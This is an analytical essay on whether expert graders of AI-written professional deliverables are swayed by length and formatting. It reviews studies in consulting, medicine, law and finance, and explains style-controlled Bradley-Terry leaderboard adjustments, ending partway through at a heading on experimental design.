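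When one banker gave a deliverable one of the better ratings, a second banker agreed well under half the time. The share of work that most bankers would accept with light edits is therefore probably below 13%.

Still, the second banker was 3.68 times as likely to say that a deliverable needed at most light edits when the first banker had said so as when the first had not. Both findings can hold because favourable ratings were rare. For instance, if second bankers favourably rated 10% of the work that the first had not rated favourably, they would favourably rate about 37% of the work that the first had.

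Bankers agreed much more on narrow questions. Dücker and colleagues had two bankers independently mark every criterion in their sample, and the two gave the same mark 92.1% of the time. A five-point rating leaves more room for disagreement than a pass-or-fail mark, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But bankers seem to agree fairly well on whether a particular requirement has been met when asked to check it. Their overall judgments may differ because they weigh layout and errors differently, or because each notices different errors. Bankers pointed out very different flaws while developing the rubrics, which suggests that the second reason explains at least part of the disagreement.

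## Expert ratings of AI work in other professions

Bankers agreed far more often on whether a deliverable met a specific requirement than on how good it was overall. Separate ratings of form and correctness should therefore be more informative than a single overall rating. A few studies in other professions have collected separate ratings, but many others recorded only an overall preference or collected ratings of format and content without checking the facts.

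### Persuasive wrong answers in consulting

In 2023, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) worked with academic researchers to test how GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, affected its consultants' work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 758 consultants. The researchers gave 373 of them a business case designed to be hard for GPT-4. These consultants had to tell a chief executive which of the company's brands had the most growth potential and how to improve that brand. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

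Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts for it. Two sets of graders, BCG consultants who weren't in the experiment and business school students, then scored each recommendation from 1 to 10 on how clear, persuasive and coherent it was, without being told the right answer.

| Group | Right recommendation | Average coherence score |
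|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompt overview | 60.0% | 7.3 |

The two groups of consultants who used AI argued more coherently than the group without it, but they were wrong more often. A manager who ranked the three groups on coherence would therefore put the most accurate group last. The difference between the two AI groups is less certain than the difference between either of them and the group without AI.

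Even the wrong answers scored well. Without AI, wrong recommendations averaged 5.3 and right ones 6.0. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher, after adjusting for their earlier performance and background. By that estimate, wrong answers written with GPT-4 would have averaged about 7, roughly a point above right answers written without it. The estimate is rough because only about 20 consultants without AI got the case wrong, if the three groups were equal in size, and those who went wrong with GPT-4 may have been better writers than those who went wrong on their own.

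The graders were asked to judge the argument rather than the answer, so their scores don't mean they were fooled. Coherence also covered more than presentation, since the rubric gave credit for things such as practical proposals and sound business reasoning. But the quality of the argument was a poor guide to whether the recommendation was correct, so a client who relied on the argument without redoing the analysis could easily have picked the wrong brand.

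The other 385 consultants worked on 18 questions about developing a new shoe, which suited GPT-4 much better. Graders scored the answers written with AI 30% to 34% higher than those written without it. Three shoe design experts later regraded the answers to all 18 questions and found even larger gains. Dell'Acqua and colleagues consider this agreement strong evidence that AI-generated content does not systematically fool graders. The evidence is weaker than that because both sets of graders read the same polished answers and could have shared the same bias.

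Another check came closer to separating ideas from their presentation. The researchers showed design students the consultants' shoe ideas one at a time and asked them to rate each idea's creativity, ignoring grammar and spelling. The ideas produced with AI still scored higher, but only by 12% to 14%. Part of the original gain may have come from how the answers were written. But this check covered only the first question, so the gain may instead have been smaller because GPT-4 was more useful for writing memos than for coming up with shoe ideas.

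GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model might well solve the brand case. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model can bring any given task within AI's ability. The 2023 error rates are therefore out of date. The experiment is still useful because, unlike most later studies, it had a right answer to compare with the graders' scores.

### Long chatbot answers and short replies from doctors

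The debate in medicine began with Ayers and colleagues (2023), who asked clinicians to compare ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions with replies that physicians had posted on a public forum. The clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answers, which were longer. Critics objected that the graders may have been rewarding length. Physicians who answer strangers online have little reason to write long replies, and a short reply may look careless next to a long one even if its advice is just as good.

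*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with online participants instead of clinicians as raters. The participants also rated the chatbot's answers as better and more empathic. The researchers found that those answers had more medical information, more reassurance and a clearer structure. If the information was correct, some of the extra length was useful content.

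When AI and human replies barely overlap in length, it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of length on ratings from that of authorship. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024), AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and clinicians' replies 254. Satisfaction was higher with the AI replies, at 3.96 compared with 3.05. Among the clinicians' replies, longer ones tended to be rated higher, but length made no clear difference among the AI replies. Length may help only up to a point, since someone who already has four paragraphs probably doesn't want more. But an AI reply two standard deviations shorter than average would be about as long as a clinician's reply two standard deviations longer than average, so there are few replies of equal length to compare. Some tests of medical AI now adjust scores for length for this reason.

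Evaluators don't always prefer more complete answers. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, from 2025, six evaluators compared ChatGPT's answers with doctors' answers to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease. They rated ChatGPT's answers significantly more complete but preferred them only 48.4% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The average scores were nearly identical, at 3.98 for ChatGPT and 3.95 for the doctors. The doctors presumably did better on some other criterion that mattered enough to the evaluators to offset ChatGPT's advantage in completeness.

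Physicians beat ChatGPT at advising on drug treatment in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, although their answers had a median length of 77 words compared with 186 for ChatGPT. This is some evidence against a bias towards length, but the three evaluators, who ranged from a beginner to an expert, correctly identified between 98.6% and 100% of the chatbot's answers as AI-written. If they thought less of AI advice, that could have outweighed any preference for longer answers. Beliefs about authorship affected ratings in the study of empathy, where participants gave higher empathy ratings to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who had actually written them.

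*Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* provides the clearest medical evidence on correctness. It compared nurses' notes with three chatbots' answers to 195 real client questions.

| Source | Median length | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 25 words | 98.5% |
| Alice | 105 words | 85.2% |
| Azure | 83 words | 69.3% |
| ChatGPT | 137 words | 64.8% |

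The nurses' notes were by far the shortest and the most often correct, while ChatGPT's answers were the longest and the least often correct. A grader who took length as a sign of quality would have ranked ChatGPT first. The comparison with the nurses is unfair to the chatbots, though, because the researchers tested them only on the 192 questions the nurses had answered correctly, so a chatbot could never get credit for a question that a nurse had got wrong. This problem doesn't affect the ranking among the chatbots, but three chatbots are too few to establish a general relationship between length and correctness.

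The study did not measure whether experts preferred the longer answers, so it can't show that length misleads them. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots' answers were longer, more detailed and harder to read than physicians' answers, but it did not check whether the extra detail was correct.

### Separate marks for clarity and accuracy in law

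*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) provides a better example of separate marks, from law. In autumn 2024, 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan each completed six assignments, including a memo for a partner, a non-disclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview (an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem before answering) and two with Vincent AI (a legal tool that looks up sources before answering).

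The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), specified that law professors would give each assignment separate marks from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the grading was blind.

Overall quality was the plain average of the five marks:

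overall = (accuracy + analysis + organisation + clarity + professionalism) / 5.

Three of these five mostly concern form, so form had about 60% of the weight. If an AI tool raised organisation, clarity and professionalism by one point each and changed nothing else, overall quality would rise by 0.6 points. A gain in overall quality therefore doesn't imply a gain in accuracy.

The results partly fit that pattern. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025), o1-preview raised overall quality by roughly 10% to 28% on four of the six assignments, and Vincent AI raised it by 8% to 15%. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students analysed a single document they had been given.

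As well as improving the form of the work, o1-preview substantially improved the legal analysis in three of the six assignments. But the work contained 11 hallucinations, such as invented authorities, across roughly 250 assignments, compared with three for Vincent AI. Needham (2025) notes in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that the number of hallucinations with Vincent AI was about the same as for students working without AI.

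The separate marks are evidence against a halo effect. If clear writing had made the professors think the law was right, the accuracy marks should have risen with the clarity marks, and they mostly didn't. The professors' detailed rubrics may have helped them judge the two separately. A halo effect is still possible, because AI could have made the work slightly less accurate while its clarity raised the accuracy marks by a similar amount.

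### Law professors and answers of matched length

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas et al., 2026), a later comparison, dealt with length directly. Sixteen US law professors wrote and answered 40 typical questions from contracts courses, then judged 2,918 anonymised comparisons between human and AI answers. They preferred the AI answers 75.33% of the time on average.

Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so those features can't account for much of the AI's lead. Wording could still account for some of it, since even a short, well-organised answer can be tiring to read. The best instructor also did about as well as the models, so part of the 75% reflects the uneven quality of the professors' answers.

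The professors also flagged 12.06% of the human answers, but only 3.53% of the AI answers, as potentially harmful to students' understanding. The AI answers therefore did better on this rough measure of correctness as well as on preference. However, the professors could flag only the problems they noticed, and they might have missed a smoothly worded mistake and preferred the answer that contained it. Many of the questions also had no single right answer. Stanford Law School quotes Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, as saying that two opposing legal arguments can both be good.

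Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI products, scored legal research on three criteria and found that AI did better than lawyers on all of them. Overall, the AI tools scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Legal Cheek, a legal news site, gives the separate scores. On accuracy, the AI tools averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%. On appropriateness, which presumably includes how well an answer suits its reader, the specialist legal tools scored 70%, ChatGPT 67% and the lawyers 60%.

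AI's lead over lawyers on accuracy was about as large as its lead on appropriateness, so better presentation alone doesn't explain why AI scored higher. AI led on average, but lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. The study tested answers to research questions, which are easier to check than a contract or a financial model.

### Legal studies with a single mark

In other legal studies, graders considered both form and accuracy, but their marks don't separate the two. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), graders marked an AI script and a top human candidate's script from an Indian exam for Supreme Court advocates, without knowing which was which. Their instructions were to verify that cited authorities exist and to give partial credit for sound reasoning even if it was "imperfectly expressed". These are good safeguards against being misled by style, but each question got a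 single mark that also covered structure and language, so it is impossible to tell from the marks how well the safeguards worked.

Length also complicated the ratings in *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025). A human expert's summaries got the lowest scores, and evaluators complained that some were "too brief and missing essential evidence". A few evaluators mistook the summaries for AI work because they lacked depth. The researchers suggest that the expert wrote shorter summaries because they were for an academic exercise. The scores don't show whether the summaries left out essential evidence or just covered it in fewer words.

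Experts can be less impressed by surface features than an automated grader. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested AI models on an examination for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which has separate marks for substantive value and for style and language. GPT-4o graded the written answers and gave Claude 90 points and Bielik, a Polish model, 85, although the researchers considered Bielik's answer much worse. GPT-4o was far more generous than the examining committee about the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. The researchers say its feedback focused more on surface characteristics than on the merits. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results may not apply to current automated graders.

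### Format and content in business briefs

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) asked finance professionals about format and content separately, but its results are easy to misread. It collected 3,853 evaluations from 411 professionals, 107 in a pilot round and 304 in a larger one.

The professionals read briefs on publicly traded companies, covering questions such as how a firm's strategy had changed or what drove its growth. For each of 520 questions, they saw answers from three unnamed AI models side by side and chose the best on content, on format and overall. The table leaves out votes that rated the three answers about the same.

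| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 37.4% | 30.6% | 32.0% |
| Format | 37.7% | 24.0% | 38.3% |
| Overall | 37.0% | 27.1% | 35.9% |

Model C came first on format but Model A came first overall, which seems to be weak evidence that format isn't what mainly drives overall preference. Model C led on format by only 0.6 points and Model A led overall by only 1.1, and with fewer than 4,000 votes, either gap could easily be chance.

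The other figures suggest that format did matter. Model C trailed Model A by 5.4 points on content, but by only 1.1 overall. Suppose that each model's overall share is a weighted average of its other two shares, with weight *w* on format:

overall = *w* × format + (1 − *w*) × content.

*w* is 0.53 for Model B and 0.62 for Model C. Model A's shares are too close together to be informative. By this rough measure, format counted for slightly more than content. The calculation uses totals rather than individual votes, so it can't establish that format caused anyone's choice. Professionals who liked an answer overall may also have favoured it on both of the other questions.

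There is better evidence that length didn't determine the votes. In the pilot round, answers averaged 315 words for Model A, 469 for Model C and 696 for Model B. Model B's answers ranked last on every question, including the one about relevance and completeness.

None of these votes measures correctness. The participants regularly read or wrote business briefs but weren't specialists in every question, so Ling and colleagues call them semi-experts. They spent less than five minutes on each question, compared with over an hour per comparison in GDPval, and nobody checked the facts in the answers. The researchers acknowledge that seeing answers side by side may draw attention to visual features and discourage close reading.

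For a question about T-Mobile's average profit margin over five years, all nine participants chose the answer with a structured table and extra measures of profitability. One of them explained that another answer "uses approximation and would be considered less reliable". This participant was judging reliability at least partly by wording, since a precise figure can be less accurate than an approximate one.

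In a follow-up, 100 other professionals compared the winning answers to 50 of the questions with versions that an AI model had revised to address the earlier participants' criticisms, often by adding tables and summaries. Average ratings rose from 6.87 to 7.33 out of 10. But answers that had originally scored 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average, which the researchers attribute to unnecessary restructuring. Some decline was likely anyway, since exceptionally high scores are usually partly due to luck. The revisions changed content as well as layout, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of presentation alone.

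### Where form and correctness came apart

| Relationship | Study | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Diverged | Dell’Acqua and colleagues | More coherent recommendations, fewer right answers |
| Diverged in part | Schwarcz and colleagues | Form improved reliably, accuracy only sometimes |
| Diverged on length | *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information* | The longest answers were the least often correct |
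| Agreed | Vals AI | AI ahead on accuracy and appropriateness |
| Agreed, on a rough measure | Salinas et al. | AI answers preferred and less often flagged as harmful |
| Could not be separated | Ling and colleagues | Separate votes on format and content, but no check of the facts |

The forum study by Ayers and colleagues, the other medical comparisons and the two Indian legal studies also belong in the last group. The Polish exam had separate marks, but its main lesson is about the automated grader.

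The two experiments on AI-assisted professionals and students used GPT-4 and o1-preview, while the two studies in which form and correctness agreed are more recent. Perhaps newer models are accurate enough that their better-written answers are usually also more correct. The designs differ too much to be sure, because the older experiments tested people working with AI and the later ones tested AI answers on their own. Even if newer models are that accurate on average, experts might still miss the errors that remain.

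## Win rates after statistical control for length and formatting

Nobody can now ask GDPval's graders for separate verdicts on form and accuracy. But anyone with the verdicts and the files could estimate how closely the verdicts followed length and formatting, and what the win rate would have been if the two sides had been equal in both. Researchers call this adjustment style control. They developed it for websites where the public votes between chatbot answers, and most available results still come from them.

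### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry model

Leaderboards that rest on votes generally use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength score, β. If *P* is the chance that competitor 1 beats competitor 2, the model assumes that

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β₁ − β₂.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of winning. A competitor that wins 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41, so it is about 0.41 stronger than its rival. Two equally strong competitors have a gap of zero and each win half the time. A computer looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps matter, so researchers fix one competitor's score and measure the others from it. Multiplying the strengths by about 174 puts them on the Elo scale.

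Nothing in this equation describes the outputs themselves. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in August 2024, adds four of their features. LMSYS was the research group behind Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a question, read two unlabelled answers and vote for one. Its regression is

ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β₁ − β₂ + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄.

Each *z* measures how far the two answers differ on one feature. The features are length in tokens (short chunks of text, often a word or part of one) and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. If one answer has *a* tokens and the other *b*, the length feature starts out as

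(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. A 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then normalises each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation of that feature across all the votes.

Each style coefficient γ estimates how much the log-odds of winning rise when an answer has a one-standard-deviation advantage on that style feature and everything else in the equation stays the same. The model coefficients β now estimate how the models would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting.

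The regression can separate style from strength only because the difference in style between two models varies from question to question. Suppose model A usually beats model B, but wins more often when its answer is longer than usual. The regression attributes those extra wins to length. If A's answers were always longer than B's by the same proportion, votes between the two couldn't show whether A was winning on length or on content.

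### Chatbot Arena's results in 2024

LMSYS fitted the regression with length alone, with the three formatting features alone, and with all four features. The last column of the table uses the coefficients from the full regression to give the chance that an answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in a feature beats an otherwise equal rival.

| Feature | Length only | Formatting only | All four | Win chance |
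|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | – | 0.249 | 56.2% |
| Lists | – | 0.111 | 0.031 | 50.8% |
| Headers | – | 0.044 | 0.024 | 50.6% |
| Bold | – | 0.056 | 0.019 | 50.5% |

The length coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer has 1.28 times the odds of winning (e^0.249), which raises an evenly matched answer's chance from 50% to 56%. A model's overall gain from length depends on how much longer its answers are on average, which for most models is probably less than a full standard deviation.

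The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once length was added to the regression. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the earlier coefficient included part of the effect of length. The length coefficient could be inflated in the same way, because longer answers may also be better in ways that LMSYS didn't measure.

Some models' ranks changed a lot.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
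|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control moved GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model whose high rank had puzzled people, from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rose from 16th to 10th. These rank changes overstate the changes in score, because models with similar scores shared a rank and a few points could move a model past several others. The leader, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first. Llama 3.1 405B stayed 6th overall and rose only from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, though LMSYS lists it among the models that rose substantially.

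Companies have long since replaced all of these models, and the voters were members of the public who didn't have to know the subject, open any files or explain their choice. The 56% figure therefore can't be applied to an accountant who spends an hour comparing two workbooks. She might care much less than the voters did about length, but she might care more about formatting, because a badly formatted workbook is harder to use than a badly formatted paragraph.

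LMSYS called its analysis observational and warned that it could mistake an effect of accuracy for an effect of length. For example, when a model writes out its reasoning step by step, the answer gets longer and may also become more accurate, but the regression measures only the length. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to settle such questions.

### Newer leaderboards

Chatbot Arena later became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients were "fairly stable" over time. The company has also tried controlling for other features, including emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues added in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* because newer models seemed to write more expressively than older ones.

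Style control appears to be Arena's default for text. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 its web search leaderboard switched back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. The switch would probably have been unnecessary if the ordinary model had been the default. Style coefficients estimated in one setting may also not apply in another, since even two kinds of chatbot answer on the same website needed different treatment.

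In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through, and in these comparisons voters favoured the answer on the left. Models also had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Researchers can add a term for almost anything they can record about a comparison, so for GDPval they could add one for whether a deliverable revealed its author.

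Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard inside a chat app. The app occasionally shows a user two unlabelled answers to the same message, one from the model she is using and one from a rival. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These are raw figures, so they partly reflect the quality of the models that write longer answers.

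Scale AI controls for length, formatting, loading time and which model the user was already talking to. With the first three controls applied together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to eighth, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Both Gemini models tended to write long answers. Controlling for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth, because it often returned plain text where other models used headings and lists. With all three controls, o3 was ninth again.

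Oddly, voters preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern. Reasoning is an obvious candidate, because models that reason before they answer are slower, and Scale AI found that the reasoning versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on harder questions. Controlling for loading time alone dropped the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh. That drop may partly correct a bias and partly penalise the model for time it spent improving its answers.

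Scale AI's voters were unusually well educated. About 89% had a college degree, and 57% had an advanced or professional degree. But they mostly asked everyday questions, and few questions required more than an undergraduate's knowledge.

### Style-controlled results by profession and difficulty

The closest thing to style-controlled verdicts from professionals also comes from Scale AI. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, took 108,176 comparisons from the same app and sorted the voters into 12 professions by the job titles on their CVs. They then tested whether adding profession to a regression with the style controls improved its predictions of votes.

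Professions differ in which models they prefer. The test statistic was 392.62, when a value of around 209 would be expected if profession made no difference. The effect persisted after the researchers controlled for the topic of the question, so the differences don't come only from asking about different subjects. On coding questions, for instance, software engineers rated the Claude 4.5 models more highly than other people did.

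With so many votes, even small differences between professions can produce a large test statistic. Gu and colleagues also don't report separate style coefficients for each profession. Lawyers might give length half as much weight as other voters do, or the same weight, and still prefer different models. The voters were all judging chat answers, so the results are weak evidence of how a banker weighs a workbook's formatting against its formulas.

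Since November 2025, Arena has had an Expert leaderboard and eight leaderboards for groups of occupations. Arena builds these by selecting prompts, not by checking voters' qualifications, so the names are slightly misleading. According to the changelog, the Expert leaderboard uses the 5.5% of prompts that show the deepest and most specific reasoning, though Arena elsewhere describes them as prompts from expert contributors. People who ask such questions probably tend to know the field, and on Arena they generally judge the answers to their own questions.

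Even after style control, rankings on expert prompts can differ sharply from general rankings. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 have nearly equal general scores, 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Claude leads 1545 to 1440, which corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons with Grok.

LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. The gaps could also arise because harder questions expose differences in ability that easy questions don't, whoever is voting. Either way, scores still vary with the kind of work after the average effect of style is removed. LMArena doesn't say whether length and formatting influence votes less on expert prompts than on prompts in general, so readers can't judge whether expertise makes voters less susceptible to presentation.

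### Fixed adjustments for length

Style control estimates the effect of length from the votes. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, instead adjusts for length at a fixed rate. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, and an AI grader checks which criteria an answer meets. A longer answer has more chances to meet them, so a model could raise its score just by covering more points.

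Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains the adjustment that OpenAI reports. If *L* is the length of the answer in characters, then

adjusted score = raw score − 2.99 × (*L* − 2,000) / 500.

An answer of 3,500 characters loses about nine percentage points, and one of 1,000 characters gains about six. For HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with clinicians, the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters instead of 2.99, so the 3,500-character answer would lose only about four points.

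Adjusting for length would matter a good deal in comparisons like the one between AI and clinicians' replies to patient messages, where the AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and the clinicians' averaged 254. At the HealthBench rate, the adjustment would raise the clinicians' score by about seven points relative to the AI's.

A fixed rate is easy to understand and treats every model alike. But it deducts as many points for 500 characters about a dangerous drug interaction as for 500 characters of reassurance, although the first may offset the deduction by meeting a rubric criterion. Taken literally, the formula also gives nearly 12 points to a one-word answer that meets no criteria.

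For office work, AA-Briefcase rates presentation separately, which makes adjusting for length and formatting less necessary, although its headline rating combines the presentation ratings with the other scores. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis lists no style terms in the Bradley-Terry model behind the ratings. AI models judge both tests, so adjusted ratings would still show those models' preferences rather than experts' preferences.

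### From chat answers to files

Researchers can easily count headers and bold passages in a chat answer, but for a workbook or a slide deck they would need other measures and would have to decide which ones count as style.

| Feature | Possible measure | Style or substance |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words, pages or slides | Style, unless the extra pages cover something the client needs |
| Charts | Number of charts | Mixed |
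| Rendering defects | Cut-off text, overlapping boxes, black squares | Functional formatting |
| Visual quality | Blind ratings by people who don't grade the task | Mostly style |
| Live calculations | Share of calculated cells that contain formulas | Substance |

Software could count pages, slides and charts. Researchers could find rendering defects by converting every page to an image and having people or an AI model mark the faults, much as GPT-5 did when told to inspect its own work.

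Overall visual quality is harder to measure. If the graders rate it themselves, a halo effect could distort the ratings. It would be safer to ask designers who haven't read the request, and to blur the text so that they can't judge the content. Blurring hides some of what makes a page good, such as whether the most prominent number is also the most important, but that number's importance is a matter of substance.

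The regression should not include the share of cells with formulas as a style feature. If bankers preferred workbooks with live formulas to hard-coded ones like Claude Opus 4.6's, controlling for formulas as formatting would remove that preference from the win rates as if it were a bias.

Formulas still belong in the regression, but as a measure of substance. So do a rubric score for correctness and a count of invented facts. In preference studies by the legal AI company Harvey, which Artificial Analysis mentions, experts said that hallucinations were a primary factor in choosing between two otherwise comprehensive responses. Let *x* be the difference in substance between the two deliverables, measured in one of these ways. The regression becomes

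ln[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = β₁ − β₂ + γ*z* + δ*x*.

Researchers would then calculate the adjusted win rate by setting *z* to zero and leaving *x* unchanged. Setting both to zero would estimate how often the model would win if its work were no more correct than its rival's, which isn't what an employer wants to know.

How each feature is scaled also matters. The relative formula gives the same value for decks of 40 and 20 slides as for decks of four and two, although 20 extra slides burden the reader far more than two. LMSYS describes an alternative from another test, AlpacaEval, which takes the absolute difference and applies a function that levels off when the gap becomes very large. A plain difference would be enough for features that are already proportions, such as the share of pages with defects.

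### A worked example

Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with professionals, and there are no ties. Its deliverables are consistently one standard deviation better formatted than the professionals', and the regression gives formatting a coefficient of 0.30. (These numbers are invented.)

The model's log-odds of winning are ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.405. The formatting advantage contributes 1 × 0.30. Removing it leaves 0.105, or odds of 1.11 to 1. The model's win rate would then be about 53%, still slightly ahead but with most of its lead gone.

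If half of the formatting advantage has real value to the client, because it comes from labelled tabs and legible charts rather than colour schemes, then only the other half should be subtracted. Subtracting 0.15 leaves 0.255, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

The regression can't determine whether the adjusted win rate is 53% or 56%, because both are consistent with the same votes. Choosing between them requires deciding how much of the formatting is part of the job. People who hold different views of expert grading could therefore agree on every number in the analysis and still disagree about the adjusted win rate.

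Scale AI counts a tie as half a win when it fits the regression, and researchers could do the same with GDPval's ties. The adjusted figure would then lie between the win rate and the win-or-tie rate, which were 21 points apart for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Anyone comparing it with a published score would have to check that both count ties the same way.

### Where the adjustment can go wrong

The coefficient of 0.30 may be wrong. If polish and correctness tend to go together, the regression would attribute to formatting some wins that were due to correctness, unless it also included a measure of correctness. Suppose researchers in the invented example added a rubric score and the formatting coefficient fell to 0.10, a smaller proportional drop than the one for lists when LMSYS added length. Removing the formatting advantage would then leave a win rate of about 58%, compared with 53% when the regression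 didn't include the rubric score.

Statistical control can also remove too little of the effect of style. A regression that controls for page and chart counts but not typography leaves the effect of typography in the model's strength score, so the adjusted win rate would still include some reward for looks. The adjusted rate is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on how good the work is.

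The adjustment also uses the same coefficient for every comparison. This is tolerable in chat, but an attractive layout is presumably worth more in a marketing deck than in a dosage table. The business briefs, where the longest answers ranked last, suggest that length may help up to a point and then hurt, and a single coefficient can't capture that reversal.

Averaging the effect of polish across all deliverables is especially misleading if polish works by hiding errors, because it would then help flawed deliverables a good deal and sound ones hardly at all. The regression would show a modest average effect, and the adjusted win rate would be roughly right overall but wrong for the flawed deliverables, which matter most. To detect this, researchers would need an independent count of errors and a term that lets the effect of polish vary with that count.

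Expert studies also have far fewer comparisons than public websites. When two sides are fairly evenly matched, the standard error of a style coefficient is roughly 2/√*n*, where *n* is the number of independent comparisons. If GDPval's 1,980 comparisons per model were all independent, an estimated coefficient of 0.30 would have a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.39, and the adjusted win rate in the example would lie between 50% and 55%.

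The comparisons aren't independent, because nine of them share each task and the same human deliverable. If each task counted only once, *n* would be 220, the interval for the coefficient would widen to 0.04 to 0.56, and the adjusted win rate could be anywhere from 46% to 59%. The real uncertainty is probably somewhere between this case and the one where every comparison is independent. It grows further if a model's formatting advantage is nearly the same on every task, because there is then little variation from which to estimate the coefficient.

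Combining the seven models in the original GDPval results would help, because it would give nearly 14,000 comparisons, with several differently formatted attempts at each task. The public subset would still have too few tasks to estimate results for a single occupation, since it has only five for each. The bankers' study, with 30 comparisons between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, is too small for this analysis. Its standard error would be about 0.37, larger than the effect in the example.

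### No published reanalysis of expert verdicts

No one appears to have published a style-controlled reanalysis of expert verdicts on professional deliverables, for GDPval or any similar test. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have released the data needed for one. The published win rates aren't enough, because a regression needs each verdict matched with the two files the grader saw.

By contrast, LMArena, which runs chatbot leaderboards, released about 140,000 conversations in July 2025, together with the votes on them and counts of their length and formatting. It has also published the code that calculates its leaderboards, including an example of style control. Anyone who doubts the coefficients can rerun the regression with features added or removed.

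A useful release from GDPval would list the task, an anonymous grader code, both deliverables and the verdict for each comparison. The grader codes would let researchers estimate whether some experts put more weight on formatting than others. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish all of this, for instance if the professionals who made the human deliverables didn't agree to it. But it could run the regression itself and publish the coefficients, their margins of error and a list of the features it counted as style.

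## Experiments that plant errors or remove formatting

Even if OpenAI released every GDPval verdict and the files, a regression could adjust only for features someone had measured. In the French chatbot study *What Wins a Vote?*, for example, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning, but only 19% higher once the regression adjusted for four other formatting features.

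Researchers can isolate the effect of formatting by changing only the formatting. For example, they can make a plain copy of a polished workbook, keeping the cell contents the same, and randomly choose which version each grader sees. Strict and lenient graders then end up in both groups by chance. If the polished version wins more often than the plain one, by more than chance would explain, the formatting must be the reason. GDPval's prompting experiment can't show this because it changed several other things as well.

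### The two-by-two design

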